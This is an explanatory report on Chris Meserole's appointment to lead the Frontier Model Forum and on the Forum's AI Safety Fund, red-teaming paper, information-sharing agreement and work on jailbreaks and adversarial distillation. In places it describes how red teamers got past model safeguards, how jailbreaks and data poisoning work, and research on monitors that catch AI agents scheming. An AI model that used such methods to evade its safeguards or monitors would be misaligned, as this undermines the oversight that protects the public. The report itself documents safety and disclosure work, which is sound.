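# Chris Meserole's appointment as first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum (October 2023)

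## The Forum, the appointment and the man appointed

The Frontier Model Forum is a US non-profit through which leading AI developers work together on the safety and security of their most capable models. On 25 October 2023 its four founding companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, named Chris Meserole as its first executive director. Meserole came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, where he had directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative.

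The companies announced the appointment in a joint statement, which OpenAI posted under its own name as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). They also announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers and released a first paper on red teaming, the structured probing of an AI system for harmful capabilities or weaknesses. They said they were working on a process for telling one another about dangerous capabilities and would set up an advisory board in the coming months.

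### What the companies had founded

The Forum was three months old. The same four companies, which compete to build and sell the same kind of system, had launched it on 26 July 2023. In the launch statement, Anthropic (2023) and its three partners gave it four aims:

- to advance safety research, and to enable "independent, standardized evaluations" of what models can do and how safe they are;
- to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models;
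- to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies;
- to support applications of AI to large social problems, with climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats as the examples.

The last aim concerns the uses of AI, unlike the other three, which concern its risks. It probably reflects the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had announced five days earlier, on 21 July, from seven AI companies: the four founders, Amazon, Meta and a start-up called Inflection. The fact sheet is preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The last of its eight commitments is to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, and it also gives cancer prevention and climate change as examples.

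Most of the other commitments concerned safety and security. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. According to *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, the testing commitment covered misuse, societal risks and national security, with specific mention of biology and cyber. The companies also agreed to share information on managing risks with each other, governments, civil society and academia. They would protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. They also promised ways to mark AI-generated content, public reports on what their systems can and cannot do, and research on social harms such as discrimination.

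The companies were regulating themselves and faced no penalty for breaking the commitments they had made to the White House. The administration promised to keep reminding them of their responsibilities and said it would separately pursue an executive order and legislation. The Forum gave four of the seven signatories a place to share information as they had just promised. In October, the four presented the new Fund as a way to meet their pledge on outside vulnerability reports.

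On launch day, Confino (2023) called the Forum a trade organization in the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be ...*, whose headline suggested that the group might be the first true AI lobby. The Forum says it does not lobby.

The Frontier Model Forum has since narrowed its aims, dropping climate and cancer. Its website now lists three mandates: best practices and standards, the science of safety and security, and information sharing. The Forum says its main concern is serious risks to public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats.

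### Which models count as frontier models

At the launch, the companies opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and are willing to contribute to the Forum's work. Eligibility therefore depends partly on the meaning of "frontier". The companies defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition fits only models that are about to be released, because a released model is itself an existing model and cannot exceed its own capabilities.

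The current definition is more workable. For membership, a frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison may use ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

Suppose the best model that has been on the market for at least a year scores 70 on a standard test. A company releases a new model that scores 75, while a rival's model, released three months ago, scores 90. The new model still counts as a frontier model because the rival's has not been out long enough to be included in the comparison. Nine months later, the rival's model is included, and the model that scores 75 no longer counts as a frontier model.

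So a company can trail the leader by most of a year and still qualify. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broader than the current state of the art to bring in more organisations that could contribute. The choice of tests remains open, which leaves some room for judgment about borderline applicants. The definition is also purely relative, so a model can fall off the frontier without becoming less capable. If it could help someone attack a power grid before, it still can. That does little harm in a membership rule, but the definition would be a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

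### The job

The companies described the new post in one sentence, which said Meserole would be responsible for helping the Forum fulfil its mission. They then listed the Forum's four aims, repeating almost word for word the short summary at the top of the July press release, so the Forum's own statement of purpose was in effect the only public job description. The short summary does not mention independent, standardized evaluations.

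The October statement left out most of what an outsider would need to judge how much the appointment mattered. The companies did not say how long the director would serve, who could dismiss him, or to whom he would report. Nor did they say whether he could set the budget, publish a finding that a member company disliked, or require a member to hand over information. In July they had planned a charter and an executive board "to lead these efforts", which suggests the director would work under the companies' representatives, but the October statement did not explain how he and the board would work together. According to the Forum's current website, the executive director leads the organisation, and an operating board of member-company representatives oversees him.

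In the announcement, Meserole said that powerful models held enormous promise and that realising it would require a better understanding of "how to safely develop and evaluate them".

The companies announced the appointment a week before the British government opened the first global AI Safety Summit, and Reuters (2023) mentioned the summit in its report. It is a natural guess, but only a guess, that they timed the news for it. Governments were planning rules for frontier AI, and the four developers could now point to a director, a research fund and a first technical paper.

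### Meserole before the Forum

Meserole's background was in security policy, with some technical training. His CV (Meserole, 2021) lists a doctorate from the University of Maryland in 2017 and a career at Brookings that began with a pre-doctoral fellowship in 2015. He became deputy director of Brookings' AI initiative, established in 2018, in 2019 and its director of research and policy in 2020. According to his official biography, the Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, the initiative supported research on subjects from bias and discrimination to global inequality and the legitimacy of democratic government. His listed research interests included interpretable machine learning, which covers methods for making a model's decisions understandable to people, and differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one person in it.

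Before 2023, Meserole wrote mainly about authoritarian governments' use of technology and about online extremism. He wrote *Exporting Digital Authoritarianism* (2019) with Alina Polyakova, and in July 2020 he testified on technological surveillance of religion in China at a hearing of the US Commission on International Religious Freedom. He wrote several pieces on online extremism with Daniel Byman, including a 2019 guide for technology companies to government lists of terrorist organisations. He also published on AI and war, including *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (2018).

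The two subjects are in tension, and Meserole seems to have been well aware of it. A biography from the RESOLVE Network, a research network on violent extremism, describes his interest in how authoritarian regimes exploit AI, often on the pretext of fighting extremism, and in forms of digital governance that would make the internet safer without giving up liberal values. He also organised a "track 2" (unofficial, expert-level) dialogue between the United States and China on AI and national security, with AI safety and testing on the agenda.

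Little of this was specifically about frontier models, and his CV and official biography list no job at a company that built them. The closest precedent for the new job was a role he held while at Brookings, in an earlier body that technology companies had set up to deal with a shared danger.

### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

That body is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, or GIFCT. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube formed it in 2017, when the Islamic State was using their platforms to spread propaganda. The forum built on a database of "hashes" that the industry already shared, according to Facebook's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism to Hold First Meeting* (2017). A hash is a digital fingerprint computed from a file. When one company finds a terrorist video, it can add the fingerprint to the database, and the others can recognise copies on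 their own services without anyone sharing the video itself.

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live. GIFCT's founders decided they needed something stronger, and turned their joint project into an independent charity with its own executive director. According to GIFCT (2020), the new structure had an operating board led by industry, an independent advisory committee, and working groups that included governments, academics and campaigners. By the time of GIFCT's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), it had more than 25 member companies, and the founding companies made up the operating board. The plan for the Frontier Model Forum was similar, with a few large companies on the board, a director under them, and outsiders to give advice.

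Meserole, Google and New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet jointly facilitated one of the working groups, on the algorithms that decide what people see online. Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter took part, along with the US and Irish governments and research and civil-society groups. After the Christchurch attack, technology companies had promised to review whether their algorithms amplified terrorist material. The group was to begin that review by mapping the algorithms and the ways extremists might exploit them.

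The result was GIFCT's *Content-Sharing Algorithms, Processes, and Positive Interventions Working Group* (2021). Its most useful part is a review of 11 studies on whether these algorithms push people towards extremist content. Eight suggested that they can, but the group treated this finding cautiously, with good reason. Six of the studies looked at YouTube, largely because it gave researchers a way to collect data and most platforms did not. Only two had created experimental conditions that allowed for personalised recommendations. Nearly all looked only at what an algorithm recommended, not how it arrived at the recommendation. Several also predated changes the platforms had since made to their systems.

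The group drew recommendations from this that closely resembled an AI safety agenda. It called for shared standards of measurement, because researchers had not agreed on what data they needed. It also wanted companies to let approved researchers sample an algorithm's outputs without seeing the underlying software or training data. The collective report did not represent any participant's official view, so its recommendations can't simply be read as Meserole's own opinions. The following year he co-wrote a longer GIFCT report, *Methodologies to Evaluate Content Sharing Algorithms & Processes* (Thorley, Llanso and Meserole, 2022), on how such algorithms might be evaluated.

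This is the best argument that Meserole was a sensible choice. Frontier AI presents much the same difficulty, because the companies hold the systems and most of the evidence about them, outsiders study whatever they can reach, and there is no settled way to measure the danger. Meserole had spent a year getting rival companies and several governments to work together on a document about a similar problem.

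The comparison with GIFCT has limits. Its members had all banned terrorist content before they joined, and a fingerprint of a known video is easy to share. A dangerous capability in an AI model has no fingerprint, and a company that discovers such a capability may be reluctant to tell competitors because describing it would reveal something about how good its model is.

### In office in 2026

Meserole was still the Forum's executive director on 4 June 2026, when he appeared before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security at a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. By then Amazon and Meta had joined the four founders, bringing the Forum to six members.

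Meserole (2026) said in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* that he took the job because he believed that, as models grew more powerful, trusted channels would be needed to carry information about their capabilities and risks from the industry to the public and policymakers. People tend to recall their own motives favourably, and he was speaking for the organisation he runs. But the working group he helped lead had asked for something similar in 2021, two years before the Forum existed.

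He mainly argued to the subcommittee that nobody should have been surprised by the hacking skills of the newest models, which then included Anthropic's Mythos. AI agents had been finding unknown flaws in real software since 2024. He also cited a forecast from early 2025 for SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. The best models then solved roughly 60% of its tasks, and the forecasters expected 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later reached 93%, which Meserole called only slightly above the projection.

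The general point holds up, since the trend was public knowledge, but "slightly" is more debatable. Because the scale stops at 100, it is better to compare the share of tasks that models still fail. That share fell from about 20% to 7% within months, which is roughly half the share the forecast had allowed for. A general software test is also an indirect measure of the ability to break into computers.

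Meserole argued that if the trend had caught policymakers off guard, they should treat it as a warning and strengthen the existing channels between companies and government. He thought this would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. The Forum runs one of those channels.

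## The AI Safety Fund: money, selection and grants

The AI Safety Fund was the only item in the October 2023 announcement with a stated sum of money. The four companies and four philanthropic donors together pledged more than $10 million. The donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Estonian billionaire Jaan Tallinn. In its later lists of supporters, the Forum names Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy, instead of Schmidt.

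OpenAI added a footnote to its copy of the announcement, explaining that the Packard Foundation intended to give but had not yet formally committed the money. The Forum's copy, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, has no such footnote. The Forum has continued to list Packard as a supporter, so the money probably arrived.

The Forum did not give the split between companies and donors in the announcement, its later updates on the Fund or its annual report. The foundations' grant lists and tax filings may reveal some of it. Without it, nobody can say how generous the companies were, because the $10 million could include over $2 million from each company or a few hundred thousand.

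OpenAI's copy also said the partners expected more contributions from others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for fiscal 2024 and 2025 still lists only the original four companies and four donors, without the newer members, Amazon and Meta.

The companies justified the Fund by arguing that AI capabilities had advanced quickly over the previous year and that academic safety research now had to follow. They would pay independent researchers at universities, research institutions and start-ups around the world. Most of the money was for new evaluations and red-teaming techniques aimed at dangerous capabilities.

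In the Frontier Model Forum's April 2024 post, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the Fund said it would support research only on deployed versions of models. This was an important limit because grantees would be studying systems the public could already use, and could not catch a new danger before release. The limit matters less for research that develops tests, because once a researcher has built a good test on released models, the companies can run it on their unreleased ones.

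### Keeping the donors at a distance

Researchers paid by AI companies to look for faults in those companies' products have an obvious reason to go easy on them. To address this, the companies had the Meridian Institute administer the Fund. The Institute, a non-profit consultancy founded in 1997, had long experience of bringing parties together on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health.

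Meridian would have the support of an advisory committee made up of independent outside experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. This committee was separate from the advisory board that the companies had promised for the Forum itself. TechCrunch noted, in an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *AI titans throw a (tiny) bone to AI safety researchers* (2023), that the Forum had not said who the committee's members were or how many there would be. Outsiders therefore could not tell how large a part the companies would play in the process.

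In November 2024, the AI Safety Fund opened a call for cybersecurity research. In its request for proposals, *RFP* (2024), the Fund told applicants that it was "independent of its funders" and that criticism of those funders would not rule out a grant. Applicants had to meet a conflict-of-interest policy. Grants would range from $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of a year or less, and the Fund initially aimed to support eight to ten projects across cybersecurity and biosecurity.

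The work the Fund wanted included a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) to show whether a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws. It also included "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with AI and without it. The Fund asked for a proper comparison group, since a person without AI may still have the internet, ordinary software tools or an expert to ask.

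Evaluators scored proposals on impact, feasibility, relevance to deployed frontier models and the team's qualifications. They also considered equity in the research community, plans for outside peer review, and ethics, including how the team would handle security-sensitive findings. The last criterion was open access to the results, except where publication could do harm.

These are sensible rules for a research funder. A critic of OpenAI or Google can point to them as a written assurance, and the administrator responsible for applying them had no AI products of its own. But the rules could not determine how much weight the company experts' advice carried.

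### The first round and the virology test

The companies said in October 2023 that a call for proposals would follow within a few months. Instead, the Fund awarded its first round of grants to researchers it had approached directly, and the open calls came more than a year after the announcement. Approaching researchers directly is a reasonable way to start quickly, but it makes the choice of whom to approach more important.

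In that first round, the Fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients. They worked on biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

The Fund's best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, built with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. In its June 2025 *Latest from the FMF*, the Forum counted the test among the work it had supported through the Fund. SecureBio had finished the test before the second round of awards, so its grant almost certainly came from the first.

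The test has 322 questions that combine text with original photographs and microscope images. They cover "dual-use" methods, which serve ordinary medical research but could also help someone do harm. A typical question describes laboratory work that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely problem. The researchers wanted questions that a quick web search couldn't answer, because much practical laboratory knowledge passes between colleagues and is never published. They also excluded explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a recent AI model.

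Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their declared areas of expertise. Chow reported in TIME in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6% (*AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 26.9% in its June 2024 version to 33.6% in its October 2024 version.

This result is easy to overstate, mainly because the test measures only advice, and a person who gets good advice still has to do the laboratory work. The experts' low average also shows that the questions were extremely hard, and a model that gets twice as many right as the experts is still wrong more than half the time.

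The Forum and Sentinel Bio, another pandemic-prevention non-profit, paid for a separate study that addresses this gap. Novices attempt a laboratory procedure, some with a leading AI model and some with only the internet. The Forum has not said whether any of the Fund's money went into the study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 novices. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. So at that time, at least, a model could outscore virologists on a difficult written test without helping beginners much with laboratory work.

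The virology test still served the Fund's purpose by giving companies and governments a measurement they had lacked. The researchers sent their results to the main AI companies months before publication. Anthropic began including scores in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, though Chow noted that the company had not proposed specific safeguards in response. OpenAI told TIME that it had added protections against biological risks for its latest models, and Google declined to comment on Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI, which was not a Forum member, acknowledged the research in a risk framework and said it might adopt certain safeguards.

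Developers were still using the test in November 2026, when Beam's makers reported its score on the questions that need no images. They put the full set at 279 questions, so SecureBio may have trimmed it since 2025. The average grant in the first round was about $333,000, and if SecureBio's was close to that, the money was well spent. The Forum says only that it "supported" the test's development, so it is unclear how much of the cost the Fund covered.

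This kind of research can be hard to publish. Under another grant, Nemesys Insights, a research company, produced about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help with bacterial threats. In June 2025, the Forum described the dataset as forthcoming, pending a review of whether releasing it would be dangerous. It used the same words in its annual report, published after the second round of grants that November.

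### Meridian closes and the Forum takes over

On 12 May 2025, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing, though the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a shrinking pipeline of projects and a difficult funding climate for American non-profits, after policy shifts had worsened its already poor finances. It planned to lay off most of its staff, finish by the end of September and transfer some of its projects to other organisations where possible. It did not suggest that the Fund played any part in the closure.

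The Forum took over the AI Safety Fund. A notice on the Fund's website presented this as an advantage, citing the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to emerging safety priorities. A few months earlier, the Fund had been telling applicants that it was independent of those developers.

The change removed most of the original separation between donors and researchers. Donors had given money to Meridian, which passed it to researchers. Now the Forum manages the money directly, and representatives of its member companies sit on the board that oversees it. Four of those companies helped pay for the Fund, and grantees test their models. An earlier version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the Fund as "administered independently" by Meridian, while the current version describes it as managed directly by the Forum.

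Part of this was bad luck, since the companies did not close Meridian and somebody had to manage the remaining money and the unfinished grant round. But nothing in the notice suggested that anyone had looked for another neutral administrator, and a university or established foundation could presumably have done the job.

The second round was already under way, which made matters worse. Proposals for the cybersecurity grants were due by 20 January 2025, while Meridian was in charge, and the Forum made the awards in November. It is unclear whether Meridian's reviewers had picked the winners before the Forum took over. In its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published on 11 December 2025, the Forum said it had selected the projects from more than 100 proposals through a rigorous review. The announcement does not name the reviewers, and neither it nor the Forum's annual report mentions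 the advisory committee.

The delay was also a problem because the Fund wanted short projects on current models, and some applicants waited ten months for money while the systems they planned to study got older. Meridian's collapse probably caused some of the delay.

### The second round and the remaining money

In the second round, the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. At least three of the projects concern biology. The California Institute of Technology is working on using AI to detect protein-based biological threats, Faculty AI on automated red teaming, and SecureBio on whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Nemesys also received a second grant, so at least two of the 11 had received money from the Fund before.

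One cybersecurity project, at Morgan State University, is comparing people's performance with and without AI tools. Another, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is assessing agents that can operate a computer. Several other grants fund work on keeping agents under control. Apollo Research, for instance, is building monitors that check an agent's outward behaviour for signs of scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own aims. The Forum says the round also covered synthetic content, but none of the 11 project titles obviously refers to it.

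Nothing in this list suggests that the companies steered money towards flattering research. Apollo's monitors and SecureBio's agent tests could both produce results that embarrass a Forum member. But the list doesn't include rejected proposals, where any influence would be hardest to see.

The two rounds add up as follows.

| Round | Awarded | Total | Recipients | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
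| First | 2024 | $4 million | 12 | about $333,000 |
| Second | November 2025 | more than $5.2 million | 11 | about $473,000 |
| Both | | more than $9.2 million | 23 | about $400,000 |

These figures don't quite match the Forum's other figures. In its annual report, the Forum calls the Fund a $12 million initiative, and Meserole writes there that the Forum had allocated "more than $10m" through its partnership with the Fund. The "more than $10m" figure exceeds the grants in the two rounds by at least about $800,000, which is too much to be due to rounding.

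The Forum doesn't explain the difference. "Allocated" may include Meridian's administrative costs, or money set aside for projects the Forum had not yet announced. The Forum also mentions "direct funding to grantees", separate from the Fund. Meserole may have included some of that, although his wording suggests he meant only the Fund.

The amount left is uncertain for the same reason. Subtracting the grants from $12 million leaves about $2.8 million, before any running costs. If the Forum has allocated more than $10 million of the Fund, less than $2 million remains. The Forum plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped" projects aimed at urgent obstacles in safety research. In August 2026, its page on the Fund still listed only two rounds and no new call for proposals.

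### Too small?

Critics called the Fund too small on the day it was announced. Gizmodo described $10 million as "paltry" in October 2023 and pointed out that Amazon had recently put $4 billion into Anthropic, while Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI. The Fund, including donors' money, equalled 0.25% of Amazon's investment in Anthropic.

The arithmetic is right, but an investment is a poor comparison for research grants because it buys a stake in a business and pays for computing power. TechCrunch made a better comparison with other funding for safety research, next to which the Fund was modest but not trivial. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had by one count already given about $307 million.

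In the Fund's defence, it paid for work that few others were funding. The companies had said they were filling a gap, and Schmidt Sciences, one of the donors, has since written that safety benchmarks are limited and that funding "falls far short" of what future risks require. The virology test is good evidence for this view because, according to Chow, nobody had previously done a major study of whether AI models could help with practical virology.

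The Fund is harder to defend as a substitute for money from elsewhere. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an essay on the website of the ARM Fund, another funder of safety research, mentions the Forum's $10 million and argues that independent grantmakers are still necessary because AI companies have an incentive to prefer safety measures that also help their finances. The ARM Fund wants donations, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the argument is stronger now that Meridian is gone.

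The companies have also shown that they can give more. The Alignment Project, a British-led programme that funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI's contribution alone is more than half the size of the Forum's whole Fund. The programme received over 800 applications for its first round. The Forum received more than 100 for its second round and rejected about nine in ten, so there was still not enough money for everyone who wanted to do the work.

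## The early agenda: red teaming, disclosure and information sharing

In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum made technical promises as well as financial ones. Its members would agree on common definitions, starting with red teaming, and continue publishing technical findings. They were also developing a process for warning one another about dangerous capabilities, which they called "responsible disclosure".

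Two months later, Meserole set out a work plan for 2024 in a letter, the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023). The Forum planned to publish white papers on AI safety that built on the red-teaming paper, open the Fund's call for proposals, announce its advisory board and admit new members. The letter did not mention the disclosure process, which turned out to be the slowest of the technical promises.

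### What the companies meant by red teaming

The term "red teaming" comes from cybersecurity, where a red team imitates a realistic attack on a system to find its weak points. AI companies were using it much more broadly, and the Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?* tried to define what those uses had in common. It described red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, outputs or infrastructural threats. Including infrastructural threats extends the search beyond the model's answers to the data, software and computers around it.

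Most of the paper consists of four case studies, one from each founder.

- Microsoft tested GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind its Bing chatbot, in two rounds. More than 20 of its experts first explored the raw model, looking for as many kinds of failure as they could. More than 50 then tested the chatbot itself in weekly sessions, with safeguards in place, and still found new risks.
- OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to test GPT-4, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. It reduced many of the risks they identified and acknowledged that some remained.
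- Google DeepMind automated the work. One language model wrote provocative questions, an older DeepMind model called Gopher answered them, and a scoring program picked out the harmful answers. The various versions of this method produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies.
- Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who tried to find out whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. Anthropic taught them to get past the model's safeguards and gave them a version without the usual monitoring.

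These four exercises have little in common. The definition fits them all because it leaves open who should do the probing, how long they should spend on it and what a company must do with the results. Two developers could both accurately claim to have red-teamed a model even if one had done far more work than the other. The companies had worked separately, so the paper was a collection of existing practices and not yet a shared method. In its case study, Anthropic called red teaming "more art than science" and said the process needed to be standardised before models could be compared fairly.

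Within days of Meserole's appointment, President Biden signed an executive order that told federal agencies to write guidelines for AI red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), an academic paper, found red teaming, as the order described it, "strikingly vague", and quoted in support the Forum's remark about the lack of clarity.

Anthropic also warned in its case study that, without safeguards, models might speed up the misuse of biology within two to three years, compared with tools such as search engines. That period ran from late 2025 to late 2026. The trial that found no significant benefit for novices in the laboratory used models from just before that period, so it can't settle whether Anthropic was right.

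### From red teaming to safety frameworks

The next paper, on measuring the computing power used in training, took six months. After that the pace picked up. By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, which are short explanatory papers, and five longer technical reports. Meserole had kept the promise of white papers, but red teaming does not appear in any of the later titles. The Forum moved on to the wider question of how to test models and what to do about the results.

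Common terms proved hard to establish. In December 2024, more than a year after the red-teaming paper, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* reported that evaluations still differed substantially in method, purpose and terminology.

The technical reports, which began in April 2025, deal with safety frameworks, the policies in which companies say how they will handle severe risks from their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the main steps. A company identifies the risks that worry it and sets a threshold for each, which is a level of capability at which a model could enable serious harm. It then tests whether its models have reached that level, and adds stronger safeguards if they have. A threshold for cyber risk might be the ability to break into a well-defended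 network without human help. A model without that ability could be released with ordinary protections.

By February 2026 every member had published a framework that covered advanced cyber threats. The Forum was not solely responsible for this, because the frameworks follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Forum's part was to compare and document its members' practices. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), for example, documents the known limits of members' safeguards as well as the safeguards themselves.

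This is more useful than the 2023 definition because a threshold attaches consequences to a test result. But each company still writes its own framework, and the Forum concedes that setting thresholds for cyber risk is difficult. A report on the range of current practice can help a company that wants to do better, but it sets no standard that anyone could use to fail a company that doesn't.

### Why rivals find it hard to warn each other

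A researcher at one company might discover a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Because developers build their models in broadly similar ways, the same jailbreak may well work on a competitor's model. The first company can fix its own model, but the competitor's stays exposed until the competitor finds the jailbreak or somebody tells it. Publishing the jailbreak would alert every developer but also reveal it to attackers at the same time.

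A private warning avoids that problem, but it may reveal how a model works or how good it is. Competitors also have to be careful about antitrust law, because exchanging information about products, customers or prices may be collusion or look like it.

American regulators have partly dealt with this. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law. The agencies left an exception for information that could reveal relevant business details or affect prices, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. A list of suspicious customers or a precise account of what a new model can do might fall within the exception.

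### The agreement of March 2025

The companies took 17 months to go from the promise to a signed agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says staff had spent the past year working with the members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. They had also tried out some briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its systems, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. This was a cautious start, since the material came from what the companies were publishing anyway.

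All the members signed. The information-sharing agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or "data poisoning", in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who is behind them;
- "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act on its own.

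Only member companies can receive the information, and their use of it is restricted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses. For example, a company can use a jailbreak shared by a rival to strengthen its own safeguards or design a test. It can also use the information to generate training data, but only to close a known safety gap.

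These rules should work fairly well for jailbreaks, which have few uses besides attack and defence. They're less convincing for capabilities. If Google learned that an unreleased OpenAI model could do difficult biology work, it could promise to use the information only for safety, but its managers would still know how far ahead OpenAI was, and OpenAI would know this when deciding whether to share.

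The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum has not announced any requirement to share information, so a company that finds a serious flaw can keep it private without breaking a published rule.

### What the progress report left out

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* called the first year a success. It said that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, and that this had helped them improve the safety and security of their models. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity.

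The report gives no figures and describes no cases, so readers can't tell how many warnings the companies exchanged, how quickly a warning led to a fix, or whether all the members contributed. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a working jailbreak would help attackers. But attackers would learn almost nothing from the number of warnings or the typical time from warning to fix.

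The report's examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. None is clearly a dangerous capability, although the companies had specifically mentioned such capabilities in 2023. Members may have shared information about some, since the report says they shared the covered information, but if they did, the Forum chose easier material to illustrate its success.

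The Forum's founding mandate was to build channels for sharing information between companies, governments and others, but by mid-2026 its channel included only six companies, all of them members. In February 2026 the Forum intended to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers. In May it was working to include those developers and exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

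Independent researchers find many of the flaws but have few places to report them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Adam Gleave and co-authors, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, and even its reports get an uneven response. Companies listen, but they dispute how serious a flaw is, decide for themselves when to fix it and don't guarantee that they will act.

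In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common scale for rating the seriousness of jailbreaks, as reported by Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The ratings are based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The scale is modelled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar framework some months before, developed with partners in its cybersecurity programme. A shared scale would make it harder for a company to dismiss a report as trivial and would help members decide which warnings to read first, though it would not oblige anyone to send warnings.

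### Sharing data on copied models

The best-documented use of the Forum's information-sharing channel is detecting adversarial distillation, which the companies did not mention in 2023. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* cited people familiar with the matter in reporting that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum for this purpose. FDD's brief, published two days later, said the companies had announced it.

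Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. In adversarial distillation, an outsider violates a company's terms of service by sending its model large numbers of prompts and training a new model on the answers. The outsider doesn't need to steal the original model or break into the company's computers.

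Adversarial distillation is difficult to spot. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* points out that people use the same kinds of prompt for innocent reasons. Each company also sees only its own traffic. If one group is collecting answers from three developers' models at once, the developers have a better chance of noticing if they compare what they have seen.

The safety argument is that the student model learns the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. Someone who wants a good coding model collects thousands of useful answers about code and has no reason to collect refusals, so the student learns to program but learns little about when to decline. In his written testimony to Congress, Meserole warned that a foreign state could use distilled models in its own cyber operations, and that if the developer released such a model openly, criminals anywhere could run it without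 worrying about safeguards.

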